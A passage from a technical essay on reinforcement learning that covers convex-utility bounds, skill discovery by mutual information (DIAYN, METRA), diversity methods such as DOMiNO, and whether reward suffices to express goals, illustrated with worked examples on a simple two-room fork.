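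L(d̄, λ̄) ≤ lowest cost ≤ f(d̄),

where d̄ and λ̄ are the average occupancy and the average cost vector. The upper bound holds because d̄ is achievable. The lower bound holds once the game has converged. Before that, L(d̄, λ̄) can be too high, and the safe choice is the minimum of L(d, λ̄) over all d, as in the progress check for convex costs.

The bracket can be too wide to be useful. Suppose the cost on the fork is f(p) = 4p(1 − p), which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. The highest convex function below f is zero everywhere, so the cost player settles on a constant cost and every policy is a best response. If the policy player alternates between left and right, each policy has cost 0, but their average is p = 1/2, which has the maximum cost of 1. The bracket then runs from 0 to 1, the entire range of f.

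An easy remedy in this case is to compute the cost of each policy as well as the cost of the average. Every policy's cost is a valid upper bound, and here both policies have zero cost, so the upper and lower bounds meet.

The lower bound can also be loose. Suppose the doors on the fork are unreliable, so that p can only be between 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest achievable cost is now f(0.2) = 0.64. If we compute the conjugate over all p from 0 to 1, the lower bound remains zero, so the bracket is 0 to 0.64 even for the best policy. Computing the conjugate over only the achievable values of p would raise the lower bound to 0.64. But f*(0) is then minus the lowest achievable cost, so computing it would require solving the original problem.

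A different approach is to search among many policies instead of improving one, as the zero-shot method of Bagatella and colleagues does. This search doesn't climb, so it can't get stuck at a local peak, and their guarantee doesn't require F to be concave. But they acknowledge that the search is intractable in general, so for a utility with many peaks the result depends on how well a limited number of samples covers the family of policies.

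## Which skills does mutual-information maximisation find?

An agent may have time to practise before it is given a task. It can use that time to learn several distinct behaviours, called skills, which it can choose among or adapt once the reward is specified. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a label z, and it follows the policy π(a | s, z) throughout. Training aims to let an observer guess the label from a state the agent visits. The usual measure of how much the state reveals about the label is the mutual information between the two.

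### Information as distance from the average

Let p(z) be the probability of label z, d_z the state occupancy of that skill, and d̄ = Σ_z p(z) · d_z the average over skills. The mutual information is the average rise in the log-probability of the true label once the observer has seen a state s drawn from d_z:

I(S; Z) = E[ log p(z | s) − log p(z) ].

By Bayes' rule, p(z | s) = p(z) · d_z(s) / d̄(s), so the expression in brackets is log(d_z(s)/d̄(s)). Averaging this over the states that skill z visits gives a KL divergence, and averaging over skills gives

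I(S; Z) = Σ_z p(z) · KL(d_z ‖ d̄).

This is the same KL term that measured how much parallel agents differ. With two equally likely skills on the fork, one for each room, it is again 0.9 · log 2, or about 0.624 nats, because the skill can be identified with certainty from either room, while the start state gives no information about it.

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, the best-known algorithm of this kind. DIAYN trains a classifier q(z | s), the discriminator, to predict the label, and gives the agent the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z). With a perfect classifier on the fork, each skill earns log 2 per step in its own room and nothing at the start. An imperfect classifier can only lower the average reward, so the average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information. DIAYN keeps the labels equally likely and adds a small bonus for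 random actions.

Without any task reward, a simulated half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips. A four-legged ant learned to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line. A policy fine-tuned from the best skill learned a benchmark task faster than one trained from scratch, but this comparison doesn't count the steps spent learning the skills.

### Why the skills are corners

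In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) study an idealised learner that can use any policy as a skill and give it any probability. They prove that every skill the learner uses lies at a corner of the polytope of state occupancies.

The proof rests on the convexity of KL. Suppose a skill's occupancy d isn't a corner. It is then a weighted average of corners v_i with weights α_i. Replace the skill with one skill for each v_i, and divide its probability among them in proportion to α_i. The overall average d̄ stays the same. But KL(· ‖ d̄) is strictly convex, so

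Σ_i α_i · KL(v_i ‖ d̄) > KL(d ‖ d̄),

and the mutual information has gone up. The original skill can't have been part of an optimal set. Since every corner is the unique optimum of some reward, each skill in an optimal set is the best policy for some task.

At the optimum, all the skills in use are also equally far from the average, d̄, and no other policy is further away. The derivative of the mutual information with respect to p(z) is KL(d_z ‖ d̄) − 1, so if one skill were further from d̄ than another, moving probability to it would increase the information. The skills' common distance from d̄ is the maximum mutual information.

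This limits the number of skills. The average d̄ has |S| entries that sum to one, so it lies in a space of |S| − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, some set of at most |S| of the corners in use can be reweighted to give the same average. All the corners in use are equally far from that average, so the reweighting doesn't change the information. More than |S| distinct skills can be optimal only if that many corners happen to be equally far from the same point, which Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine assume doesn't happen. The fork needs only two skills for its three states, because its polytope is a line segment.

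### Which corners are missed?

An environment can have up to |A|^|S| corners, so with ten states and four actions there can be about a million corners, but at most ten skills. The skills will then leave out some policies that are optimal for a later reward, however many labels the agent has.

For example, an agent at a fork might choose among three unreliable doors. The left door leads to room L 80 per cent of the time and to a centre room C otherwise. The right door leads to R or C with the same probabilities. The middle door leads to C half the time and to L or R a quarter of the time each. All three choices give corners of the set of achievable occupancies, but the best set of skills uses only the left and right doors, whose occupancies are each 0.499 nats from their average. The middle door's occupancy is only 0.201 nats from that average, so giving it any probability would lower the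 mutual information. If a later task gives a reward of 1 per step in room C, either skill gets 0.18, while taking the middle door would get 0.45.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine conclude that picking the best skill for a new task will often give a suboptimal result. They also tried including actions in the mutual information. In their example, this found three of the six corners of the state polytope, no more than before.

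### The best start for an unknown reward

The average of the skills has a stronger guarantee than the skills themselves. Suppose the agent starts from some occupancy measure ρ, learns the reward r, and moves to a new measure d. Its total cost is

min over d of [ (max over d⁺ of r · d⁺) − r · d + KL(d ‖ ρ) ].

The first two terms are the regret that remains after adapting, and the last is a penalty for moving away from ρ. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine prove that if an adversary picks the reward, the lowest total the agent can guarantee equals the maximum mutual information, and that starting from d̄ achieves it.

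The agent can always move to the best policy d⁺ for the reward, which gives zero regret and a total loss of KL(d⁺ ‖ ρ). The loss therefore never has to exceed the distance from ρ to the furthest corner. The adversary can force that loss by choosing the furthest corner as d⁺ and setting r(s) = log(d⁺(s)/ρ(s)), with a very low reward wherever d⁺ is zero. Any other d then has a loss at least KL(d ‖ d⁺) higher. The best starting point ρ is therefore the one that minimises the distance to its furthest corner.

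That point is d̄. Its distance to each skill equals the maximum mutual information I, and no corner is farther away. From any other start q, the average distance to the skills is I + KL(d̄ ‖ q), so the distance to at least one skill is greater than I.

On the fork, d̄ goes left and right with equal probability, and the worst cost is 0.624. If the agent starts with a policy that goes left 70 per cent of the time, an adversary who rewards going right can impose a cost of 1.084. With the unreliable doors, the best start is the average of the skills, which has a worst cost of 0.499. Visiting the three rooms evenly gives the highest state entropy but has a worst cost of 0.538. Missing the middle door does no harm here, because that door is closer to the average than the skills are.

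The theorem is about the worst case, and it assumes that the agent can move directly through the space of occupancy measures. A real agent changes the parameters of a network and has to learn from experience how they affect which states it visits. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine call their model of adaptation "somewhat unrealistic". The theorem also doesn't cover how DIAYN adapts, which is by starting from the single best skill instead of the average.

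### Does more information mean better adaptation?

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that simply picks its best skill once it is given the reward. They draw each state's reward independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and, in the simplest case, a variance equal to the number of states. The chosen skill's average return is at least about half the mutual information. For the two skills on the fork, this bound is 0.31 and the actual average return is 0.88.

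This is only a lower bound, so a start with more information can still be worse. For example, the mutual information is 0.62 nats on the ordinary fork but 0.41 in a room with three doors, each leading to its own room 80 per cent of the time and to each of the other two 10 per cent of the time. If the rewards in the rooms are independent with variance 1, though, the best skill earns 0.51 on average on the fork and 0.53 with three doors, because the third option more than makes up for the unreliable doors. Ji and colleagues give a similar example and also show that the guarantee fails if later rewards tend to vary along directions the agent can't control.

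### DIAYN and GAIL

Zahavy and colleagues found that DIAYN maximises the same divergence that GAIL, the classifier-based imitation method, minimises. If there are two equally likely labels, one for the agent and one for an expert whose behaviour is fixed, the average divergence from the mean is the convex objective given earlier for GAIL. GAIL rewards the agent when the classifier mistakes it for the expert, whereas DIAYN rewards a skill when the classifier recognises it.

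The gradient of the mutual information with respect to d_z is p(z) · [log p(z | s) − log p(z)]. DIAYN uses the bracketed term as a reward, and GAIL uses it as a cost. Because KL divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, GAIL's minimisation is a convex problem, but DIAYN's maximisation is not.

The difference shows up on the fork when both skills choose either room with equal probability. The mutual information is then zero, and so is the reward in both rooms. An imitator that matched its expert like this would have met its objective, but for DIAYN it is the worst possible outcome, even though the gradient is zero. A small asymmetry is enough to separate the skills. If skill 1 goes left 60 per cent of the time and skill 2 goes left 40 per cent of the time, skill 1 earns 0.18 in L and −0.22 in R, so it goes left more often, and the skills move apart until each has its own room.

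The two skills can be matched to the two rooms in either way. Both matchings are optimal, but their average, in which each skill goes to either room with equal probability, is not. The duality game's guarantee for averages therefore doesn't apply here.

### Labels and classifiers in practice

The corner result assumes that the learner can add labels and set their probabilities. DIAYN has a fixed number of equally likely labels, so its skills need not be corners. With two labels and three reliable doors, one skill might always go left while the other chooses the middle or the right with equal probability. The mutual information is 0.9 · log 2, the same as if the second skill always went right, because the first skill never visits either of those rooms. DIAYN's bonus for random actions then favours the random choice. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues find the same pattern in gridworlds, where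 the optimal skills divide the states evenly and each spreads its time uniformly over its own part.

Too many labels can also be a problem. If DIAYN has three labels for the unreliable doors, it maximises mutual information by assigning two of them to the same side door. The maximum falls from 0.499 to 0.458, and the middle door still goes unused.

An older method, variational intrinsic control, learns the label probabilities. In a test on the half-cheetah, it soon sampled only a handful of skills. In theory, most policies should also end up with probability zero, but that result assumes the learner has compared them all. This method instead favours whichever skills become distinct first, so the others stop getting the practice they need to improve.

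The classifier causes a different failure. Suppose there are three reliable doors and three labels, but skills 1 and 2 both go left, skill 3 goes right, and no skill has visited the middle room. Skill 1 receives a reward of log 1.5, or 0.41, per step in L. It would receive log 3, or 1.10, if it had the middle room to itself, and the exact gradient would send it there. But the classifier has no data from that room. If it gives each label probability 1/3 there, the reward is zero and skill 1 keeps going left. The information then stays at 0.573, although 0.989 is possible.

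### Skills that are far apart

With K equally likely labels, the mutual information can't exceed log K, and it reaches that limit when no two skills share a state. Suppose one skill makes the agent stand n steps to the left in a corridor and the other makes it stand n steps to the right. Ignoring travel time, the information is log 2 whether n is 1 or 100. A robot can therefore satisfy the objective by holding slightly different poses. Ji and colleagues prove that, for continuous states, the information can grow without limit while all the skills stay so close together that any smooth reward gives them almost equal returns.

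A Wasserstein distance does depend on how far apart states are. It is the smallest average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. *Measures of Dependence based on Wasserstein distances* (2025) describes a measure that averages this distance between each conditional distribution and the overall distribution, just as mutual information averages KL. In the corridor, half of each skill's probability has to move 2n steps to match the overall distribution, so this measure equals n and keeps growing as the skills separate.

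Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, start from a related measure, the Wasserstein distance between the joint distribution of states and labels and the distribution they would have if they were independent. After some simplifications, METRA learns a function φ that turns a state into a short vector, and gives the agent the reward

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for states one step apart.

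Here z is a direction, and the rewards over an episode add up to the displacement of φ in that direction. The constraint limits the distance in φ between two states to the number of steps between them, so the agent has to travel to earn a large reward. In the corridor, φ can be the position.

The researchers compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks. Only METRA learned to move a quadruped and a humanoid in varied directions from camera images alone. DIAYN and other methods based on mutual information covered little ground. Measuring coverage by the positions a robot reaches favours a method that rewards travel, but METRA's skills were also the best or close to the best on most later tasks. METRA's distance measure is symmetric, which is a limitation when moving one way is much harder than moving back, as on a steep hill.

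It is less clear that the Wasserstein distance explains the gains. In practice, METRA enforces its constraint only on average, not for every pair of neighbouring states. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls et al., 2024) shows that METRA's training of φ approximately maximises a lower bound on mutual information. Training φ on the bound itself gave the same coverage on the ant. The paper's simplified method, CSF, roughly matched METRA across six tasks.

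However, CSF uses the same reward for displacement as METRA. When Zheng and colleagues used the full bound on mutual information as the reward instead, CSF failed to discover skills. They say that the term CSF's reward omits from the bound discourages exploration. So mutual information seems adequate for learning φ, but this result is evidence against using it alone to train the skills.

Much of the later work keeps this reward and changes the distance or the representation. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) contrasts METRA's distance, which counts steps, with two earlier ones: the ordinary distance between state vectors and a distance that depends on how easily the agent can control a change. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) starts from the same Wasserstein objective and uses skill representations that account for symmetries, such as the similarity between walking north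 and walking east.

The distance can also reflect a designer's preferences. *COLLIE* (2026) describes an earlier method, DoDont, that uses a classifier's output as the distance, so the skills spread out only where the classifier rates the behaviour as desirable.

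## How can a set of policies be made diverse?

DIAYN and METRA learn skills before the agent has a task. If the agent already has one, we may want several different ways of doing it well. An engineer training a robot to walk could then choose among several gaits, and the robot might still be able to walk after a motor fails. For n policies and a task reward r, the problem is

max over d₁, …, d_n of Diversity(d₁, …, d_n), subject to r · d_i ≥ α · v* for every i.

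Here v* is the best possible return, which we assume is positive, and α, commonly 0.9, sets how close to v* every policy's return must be. This near-optimality constraint is linear in each occupancy measure, so any nonlinearity comes from the diversity measure.

### Distance between successor features

A robot has far too many states to compare occupancy measures entry by entry. Instead, the designer picks a short list of features φ(s, a), such as joint positions and speeds, and averages them over the policy's visits:

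ψ = Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

These averages are the policy's successor features, ψ. They are linear in the occupancy measure d, and equal d if each state-action pair has its own feature. The squared distance between two policies' successor features, ‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖², is therefore a quadratic function of their occupancy measures.

Suppose a two-legged robot has to keep its body upright, and its two features record whether each foot is on the ground. It has three policies:

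| Policy | Left foot on ground | Right foot on ground | Nearest other policy | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |

To move away from policy 1, policy 2 should lift its right foot more often and policy 3 its left foot. Each ends up standing on one foot, at a squared distance of 1 from policy 1. If standing on one foot earns 95 per cent of the best return, both policies meet the constraint with α = 0.9. Lying down with both feet in the air would be even further from policy 1, but it would not meet the constraint.

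### Turning distance into a reward

*Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) adds one policy at a time. The first maximises the task reward alone, and its return is used to estimate v*. Each later policy maximises a diversity reward that depends only on the policies before it, so every round is an ordinary constrained problem with a fixed reward. One version of this reward is −φ · ψ̄, where ψ̄ is the average of the earlier policies' successor features. Another is the minimum of −φ · ψ_j over the earlier policies j.

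Both versions reduce the correlation between successor features, which doesn't always increase the distance between them. For example, the robot might already have one policy that stands on both feet and one that stands on the left foot. The second version gives −1 for standing on either foot alone, so the next policy may copy the left-foot policy.

DOMiNO, which Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, trains all the policies together and uses distance directly. Its first objective is

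½ · Σ_i min_{j≠i} ‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖².

If j is the policy nearest to i, policy i receives the diversity reward

φ(s, a) · (ψ_i − ψ_j).

This is the shadow reward for policy i's own distance. In the table, it gives policy 3 a reward of −0.4 for every step with its left foot on the ground.

The reward is only part of the objective's gradient, because moving policy i also changes the nearest-neighbour distance of any policy whose nearest neighbour is i. Leaving out the terms for those other policies helps on the fork. Take the shares of time in L and R as features, and suppose one policy always goes left, another always goes right and a third picks each with equal probability. The objective is 0.61, but it would rise to 0.81 if the third policy copied one of the others. The simpler reward pushes the third policy away from its nearer neighbour, which keeps it close to the middle.

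To enforce the constraint, DOMiNO combines the two rewards with a weight that changes during training:

σ(μ_i) · r + (1 − σ(μ_i)) · (diversity reward)

Here μ_i is a Lagrange multiplier and σ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. If policy i's return falls below α · v*, μ_i rises and the task reward counts for more. If the return exceeds that level, μ_i falls and diversity counts for more. The 2021 paper uses the same rule but describes its effect backwards in one sentence. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) describes DOMiNO with the opposite sign, but there the coefficient weights diversity instead of the task.

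A fixed weight on the diversity term would be simpler but harder to control. With two policies, the task return plus a fixed multiple of the squared distance is convex in each policy's occupancy measure, so some deterministic policy is always a best response to the other policy. A small change in the weight can therefore make the solution jump from one corner of the polytope of occupancy measures to another, while satisfying a near-optimality constraint may require a policy between those corners.

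DOMiNO's second objective sets a target distance ℓ₀. Its reward multiplies the first one by

1 − (ℓ_i/ℓ₀)³,

where ℓ_i is the distance from policy i to its nearest neighbour. The factor is 0.875 at half the target distance, zero at the target and −2.375 at one and a half times the target. Policies that are too close therefore repel each other, and policies that are too far apart attract. Zahavy and colleagues took the idea from the van der Waals forces between atoms.

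### What guarantee is lost?

*Dual-Force* (2025) proves that the squared distance between successor features is convex in d_i. As with the convex utilities described earlier, maximising it can therefore leave a policy stuck at a local maximum, and the duality game's guarantee for averages no longer holds. On the fork, if the other policy stays at p = 0.4, a policy that starts at p = 0.3 moves to p = 0, where the squared distance is 0.26, although it would be 0.58 at p = 1.

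Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that their problem isn't convex and defend the method by its results. They point out that people also train neural networks successfully with algorithms designed for convex problems.

### Experiments with simulated bodies

Both papers used the DeepMind Control Suite. In 2021 the researchers judged diversity by watching videos, since the field had no agreed measure. With α = 0.9, the two-legged walker learned to stand on both legs, on either leg alone, and while stamping, and all but one of its policies met the constraint. A simulated dog trained without a diversity reward always stood on four legs, but when trained with the reward it learned several ways to stand on three.

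The 2022 experiments used five seeds and measured diversity as the distance from each policy to the nearest other policy in the set. On the walker, DOMiNO kept returns near the chosen fraction α of the best return for every set size tested. Lowering α usually allowed more diversity, though not always in the walking task, perhaps because there are few stable ways to walk only partially. Fixed weights tended to produce policies that were either good but alike or diverse but bad at the task.

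The researchers then tested whether a diverse set helps when the robot or its environment changes. They trained ten policies on the normal walker and altered the simulation in five ways. One change imitated motor failure by repeatedly disabling two joints for a fixed time. They ran each policy ten times in the altered simulation, picked the best and ran it 40 more times. Over 20 training seeds, the chosen policy did about as well under small changes as a single policy trained only on the task, and got 1.5 to 2 times as much reward under large ones. Ten policies trained without a diversity reward did no better than one, so the gain didn't come just from having ten attempts.

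Another test randomly changed the width and height of a two-legged walker's leg segments by up to 35 per cent. DOMiNO's performance again fell less than the baseline's. In both tests, the robot learned nothing new after the change and only chose among policies it already had. In the first test, it used 100 trial runs to choose, which would be a lot for a damaged robot, but about 30 were enough to beat the single policy.

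The evidence that DOMiNO adapts better than other diversity methods is weaker. SMERL, from 2020, adds a diversity reward only while a policy meets the constraint. With the best setting of its extra weight, it did about as well as DOMiNO on the altered walkers. But the researchers found that setting only by looking at the adaptation results, and the setting they chose using the normal walker did worse. DOMiNO's advantage is that it has no such weight to tune.

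In *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality*, Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues (2023) later combined the target-distance reward with separate constraints on several task rewards. They trained a four-legged robot, Solo12, in simulation to reach a target, and report that the real robot crossed obstacles in various agile ways. *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* (2023) uses the distance between successor features to evaluate skills learned from stored data. Its simulated Solo12 moved about as fast as the expert while holding its body at different heights.

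### Preparing for the least favourable reward

A designer who doesn't know the task in advance can prepare for the worst one. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, assume that the reward will be w · φ, where φ is a known list of features and w is a vector of length at most one. Once the agent learns w, it follows the best policy in its set. The set's worst-case value is therefore

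min over w of max over i of w · ψ_i.

The algorithm starts with the best policy for a random reward. It then finds the w on which the current set does worst, trains a policy for that w and adds it to the set. It stops when the new policy is no better than the old ones for that w. Finding w is a small convex problem, so nearly all the computation goes into training. The worst-case value provably rises with every policy added.

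Suppose the first policy on the fork always goes left. The worst w penalises only room L and gives a value of −0.9, so the algorithm adds a policy that always goes right. The worst w now penalises both rooms equally, which gives every policy a return of −0.64, so the algorithm stops.

But a single policy that tosses a fair coin also has a worst-case value of −0.64. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues show that a single stochastic policy can always achieve the best worst-case value, so this criterion doesn't guarantee diversity. The set of two is still more useful on the fork, because it does at least as well as the coin-tossing policy for every w. For example, if the reward is 1 in room L and 0 in room R, the agent can earn 0.9 by going left, while the coin-tossing policy earns 0.45.

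The worst-case method also did well on average across random rewards. In a 10 × 10 grid with several kinds of items to collect or avoid, it needed four policies to reach an average return of 0.1 on 500 random rewards, over ten seeds. A simpler method that trained policies for one feature at a time needed seven, and another that trained them for random rewards needed nine. In the 2021 tests with the walker, however, the worst-case reward stopped producing new behaviour after about three policies.

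### Are the differences useful?

The distance between two policies' successor features reflects only differences in the features' average values. If the features record only which feet are on the ground, a robot that hops from one foot to the other and one that jumps with both feet together can have identical successor features, because each foot can be on the ground half the time in both cases. The distance also depends on the choice of units. Measuring speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second multiplies its contribution to the squared distance by 10,000.

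Policies can also be far apart in ways that don't matter. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023) warns that if the state contains many irrelevant features, the learned strategies may differ only in those features and look almost the same. Measuring diversity by occupancy doesn't solve this problem. The paper suggests selecting the relevant features by hand, and its StarCraft and football experiments leave out the features that describe the opponents.

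Zahavy and colleagues list DOMiNO's dependence on features as a limitation. To partly address this, they replaced the walker's joint positions and speeds with features from an inner layer of the agent's network. The table gives the resulting diversity scores over 20 seeds.

| Diversity measured in | Trained on joint features | Trained on learned features |
|---|---|---|
| joint features | 1.21 | 1.01 |
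| learned features | 2.14 | 2.35 |

Policies trained to differ in one set of features also differed in the other, so a designer may not have to choose features by hand. But the network computed its features from the same joint data, which already describe the walker's movement well. The test doesn't show whether the result would hold with camera images, or whether the differences are useful. The motor-failure test is better evidence of usefulness, at least for that body and that kind of change.

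*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) derives optimal features for adapting quickly to new rewards when policies stay close to a reference policy. These features may not be the best for the related goal of making policies diverse.

### Harder tasks and larger networks

Even with suitable features, the agent has to find the alternatives before it can be rewarded for them. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) tested DOMiNO on a robot arm that had to move a rod through a maze, push a cube, press a button or flip a cube. DOMiNO explored too little, and its policies tended to settle on similar solutions. A different way to flip a cube may require a different sequence of contacts, which small random changes to each action rarely produce.

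Their method therefore first searches for a varied set of whole movements, represented as smooth curves, that do the task well. It then trains policies with DOMiNO's rewards, taking half of each training batch from the best of these movements and half from new experience. Over five seeds, it found more diverse policies than the baselines with the same total number of environment steps and without losing task performance. Since the objective stayed almost the same, DOMiNO's difficulty on these tasks seems to lie largely in exploration.

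A separate line of research, quality-diversity optimisation, often divides the space of behaviours into cells and keeps the best policy found for each. With six features and ten intervals per feature, that would mean a million cells, which is impractical if every policy is a large network. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a small population with the objective

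Σ_i f_i − Σ_{i<j} √(f_i · f_j) · exp(−‖b_i − b_j‖²/ℓ²).

Here f_i is the return of policy i, b_i is its expected discounted sum of chosen behaviour signals, and ℓ sets the range of the repulsion. Apart from a constant factor, b_i is a vector of successor features. The penalty is largest when two good policies behave alike, and it shrinks as their behaviour diverges.

The gradient again gives each policy an ordinary reward, a weighted sum of the task reward and the behaviour signals, but the task weight can become negative. For four equally good policies with identical behaviour it is −0.5, so each policy's reward would increase if it got worse at the task. Hedayatian and colleagues found that negative weights made training extremely unstable. Their algorithm, RePPO, fixes the task weight at 1 and limits the strength of the repulsion, so it does not follow the exact gradient. It also has no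 counterpart to α, so it doesn't guarantee that every policy stays near the best return.

The RePPO paper reports that, on Atari games played from pixels, the method matched the returns of standard PPO with much greater diversity. The paper also uses RePPO to fine-tune language models for mathematical reasoning, and describes this as the first such use of a quality-diversity method. In both cases, the designer still has to choose the behaviour signals.

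## Does a changing reward show that reward is enough?

The game with a changing reward lets an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm solve problems that no fixed reward can express. Zahavy and colleagues called their paper about it *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, echoing *Reward is enough* by Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021). The title suggests that the game justifies using reward to express goals, but whether it does depends on which claim about reward we mean.

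### Three claims about reward

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that pursuing "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the average total reward (quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The reward is a scalar, meaning a single number at each step.

Silver and colleagues, who include Sutton, propose that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". For example, an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn to recognise pebbles, predict the tides and persuade people to help. The reward doesn't have to describe any of these abilities. In a footnote, they warn readers not to confuse this claim with the reward hypothesis.

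Zahavy and colleagues claim that any "algorithm that solves the standard RL problem" can also solve a convex problem if another algorithm keeps supplying it with new rewards. In the same paper, they show that some convex goals "cannot be formulated using stationary reward functions".

Each claim could be true without the others. A pebble collector might become intelligent even if no reward can express state entropy. The Frank-Wolfe method minimises quadratic functions by solving linear programs, but that doesn't make the functions linear. Goals that are nonlinear in occupancy bear directly on only Sutton's hypothesis.

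### The argument for vindication

Someone who thinks that the game supports Sutton's hypothesis could argue as follows:

1. In each round, the agent maximises an ordinary reward.
2. That reward is a scalar.
3. The average of the resulting policies solves the problem.
4. Therefore, scalar reward is enough to express the goal.

The rewards are scalar, since the agent receives one number at each step. Even when a goal combines several returns, as fairness does, the cost player adds them up with weights that change from round to round.

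The average solves the problem when F is concave. But an agent that only maximises the current reward doesn't produce this average, and the reward at the optimum gives different policies the same return. Something outside the agent has to store the old policies and mix them in the right proportions.

The premise that the agent maximises an ordinary reward in each round holds only if the agent ignores how its behaviour affects later rewards. Suppose the expert on the fork goes left 70 per cent of the time, and the reward is the negative gradient of the squared distance at the agent's average occupancy so far. Once the average matches the expert, the gradient is zero and the agent receives no reward. If the agent instead goes left 60 per cent of the time in every round, the reward stays at 0.18 in room L and −0.18 in room R, and the agent receives 0.032 per round for ever. An agent that maximised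 its total reward over all the rounds would therefore do better by not matching the expert.

Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. The cost player computes each reward from F and the agent's past occupancy, so someone still has to state the goal as F. The rewards alone are a poor substitute for F. In the earlier imitation example, the agent went left in seven of the first ten rounds. If we replay the rewards from those rounds to an agent whose doors lead to the wrong room one time in five, it ends up in L 62 per cent of the time instead of 70. A cost player that still had F would correct this by sending the agent left in five rounds out of six.

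The game therefore shows that reward-maximising algorithms are useful even for some goals that rewards can't express.

### Does the reward have to be fixed?

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that Sutton's wording doesn't require the reward to be fixed or to depend only on the states the designer has chosen. Silver and colleagues let the environment's next observation depend on the whole history and treat reward as a special kind of observation, so the cost player and its records could be part of the environment. Bowling and colleagues also allow for a designer who sees more than the agent and computes the reward from those extra observations. Lemma 1 of Zahavy and colleagues rules out only fixed rewards on state-action pairs, so it doesn't refute this version of the hypothesis.

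This reply is correct, and it also suggests a way to handle an agent that looks ahead. The designer can set the reward after each run to the change in F, instead of using the gradient of F. For state entropy on the fork, the agent receives 0.325 for its first run, whichever room it enters. On the second run, it receives 0.624 for entering the other room and nothing for entering the same one. To maximise its total reward over the two runs, it has to visit both rooms. In general, the rewards add up to F applied to the pooled visits from all the runs.

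However, this changes the goal slightly. The reward favours even visits over the agent's whole life, whereas the expected-occupancy objective favours a policy whose expected visits are even. Whether this difference matters depends on which goals a history-dependent reward can express.

### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference relation between probability distributions over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A mixture of two distributions draws a history from one of them at random. The goal must satisfy five axioms:

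- **Completeness:** of any two distributions, at least one is as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
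- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They hold exactly when there is a utility u for histories such that the better of any two distributions has the higher expected utility. These four are already enough to give a reward that may depend on the whole past, because the reward for each step can be the rise in u that the step causes.

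Temporal γ-indifference makes memory unnecessary. With it, the utility of a step t followed by a history h is

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where r(t) depends only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms. They present this as a precise statement of the conditions for Sutton's hypothesis, and not as a simple yes or no.

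The theorem helps classify earlier counterexamples. In one, from Abel, Dabney and colleagues, the designer prefers one of two policies because of what it would do in a state that neither policy reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a difference in goals. In another, the goal is to take action 1 in exactly one of two states, so the better action in one state depends on what the agent did in the other. This violates γ-indifference, but adding the earlier action to the state solves the problem.

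### How entropy breaks independence

State entropy on the fork violates independence, and more memory can't repair that. Let A be "always left" and B be "always right". Both have an entropy of 0.325, so they are equally good. If independence held, they would stay equally good after we mixed each half and half with B. Mixing B with itself gives B, with an entropy of 0.325, but mixing A with B gives a fair coin toss, with an entropy of 0.949.

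The goal satisfies completeness and transitivity because F gives every distribution a number. It also satisfies continuity on the fork, because entropy changes smoothly with the chance of going left. So a designer can rank policies clearly and consistently and still have a goal that no reward expresses.

Nonlinear utilities that rank policies as some linear function does, such as the earlier log(r · d), still satisfy independence.

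Constraints can break independence even when the reward and the cost are both linear. In the earlier fork example, suppose room L gives a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1 per step, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.45. "Always right" earns nothing but meets the limit, so it is better than "always left", which has a cost of 0.9. Mixing each policy half and half with "always right" reverses this preference. "Always right" is unchanged and still earns nothing, while the mixture with "always left" meets the limit exactly and earns 0.45.

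This goal also breaks continuity. The half-and-half policy is better than "always right", which is better than "always left". But any mixture of the half-and-half policy and "always left" goes over the budget, so no such mixture is exactly as good as "always right". Bowling and colleagues use a different small environment to show that constraints can break both axioms, and conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their definition of a goal.

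### Is it irrational to prefer the coin toss?

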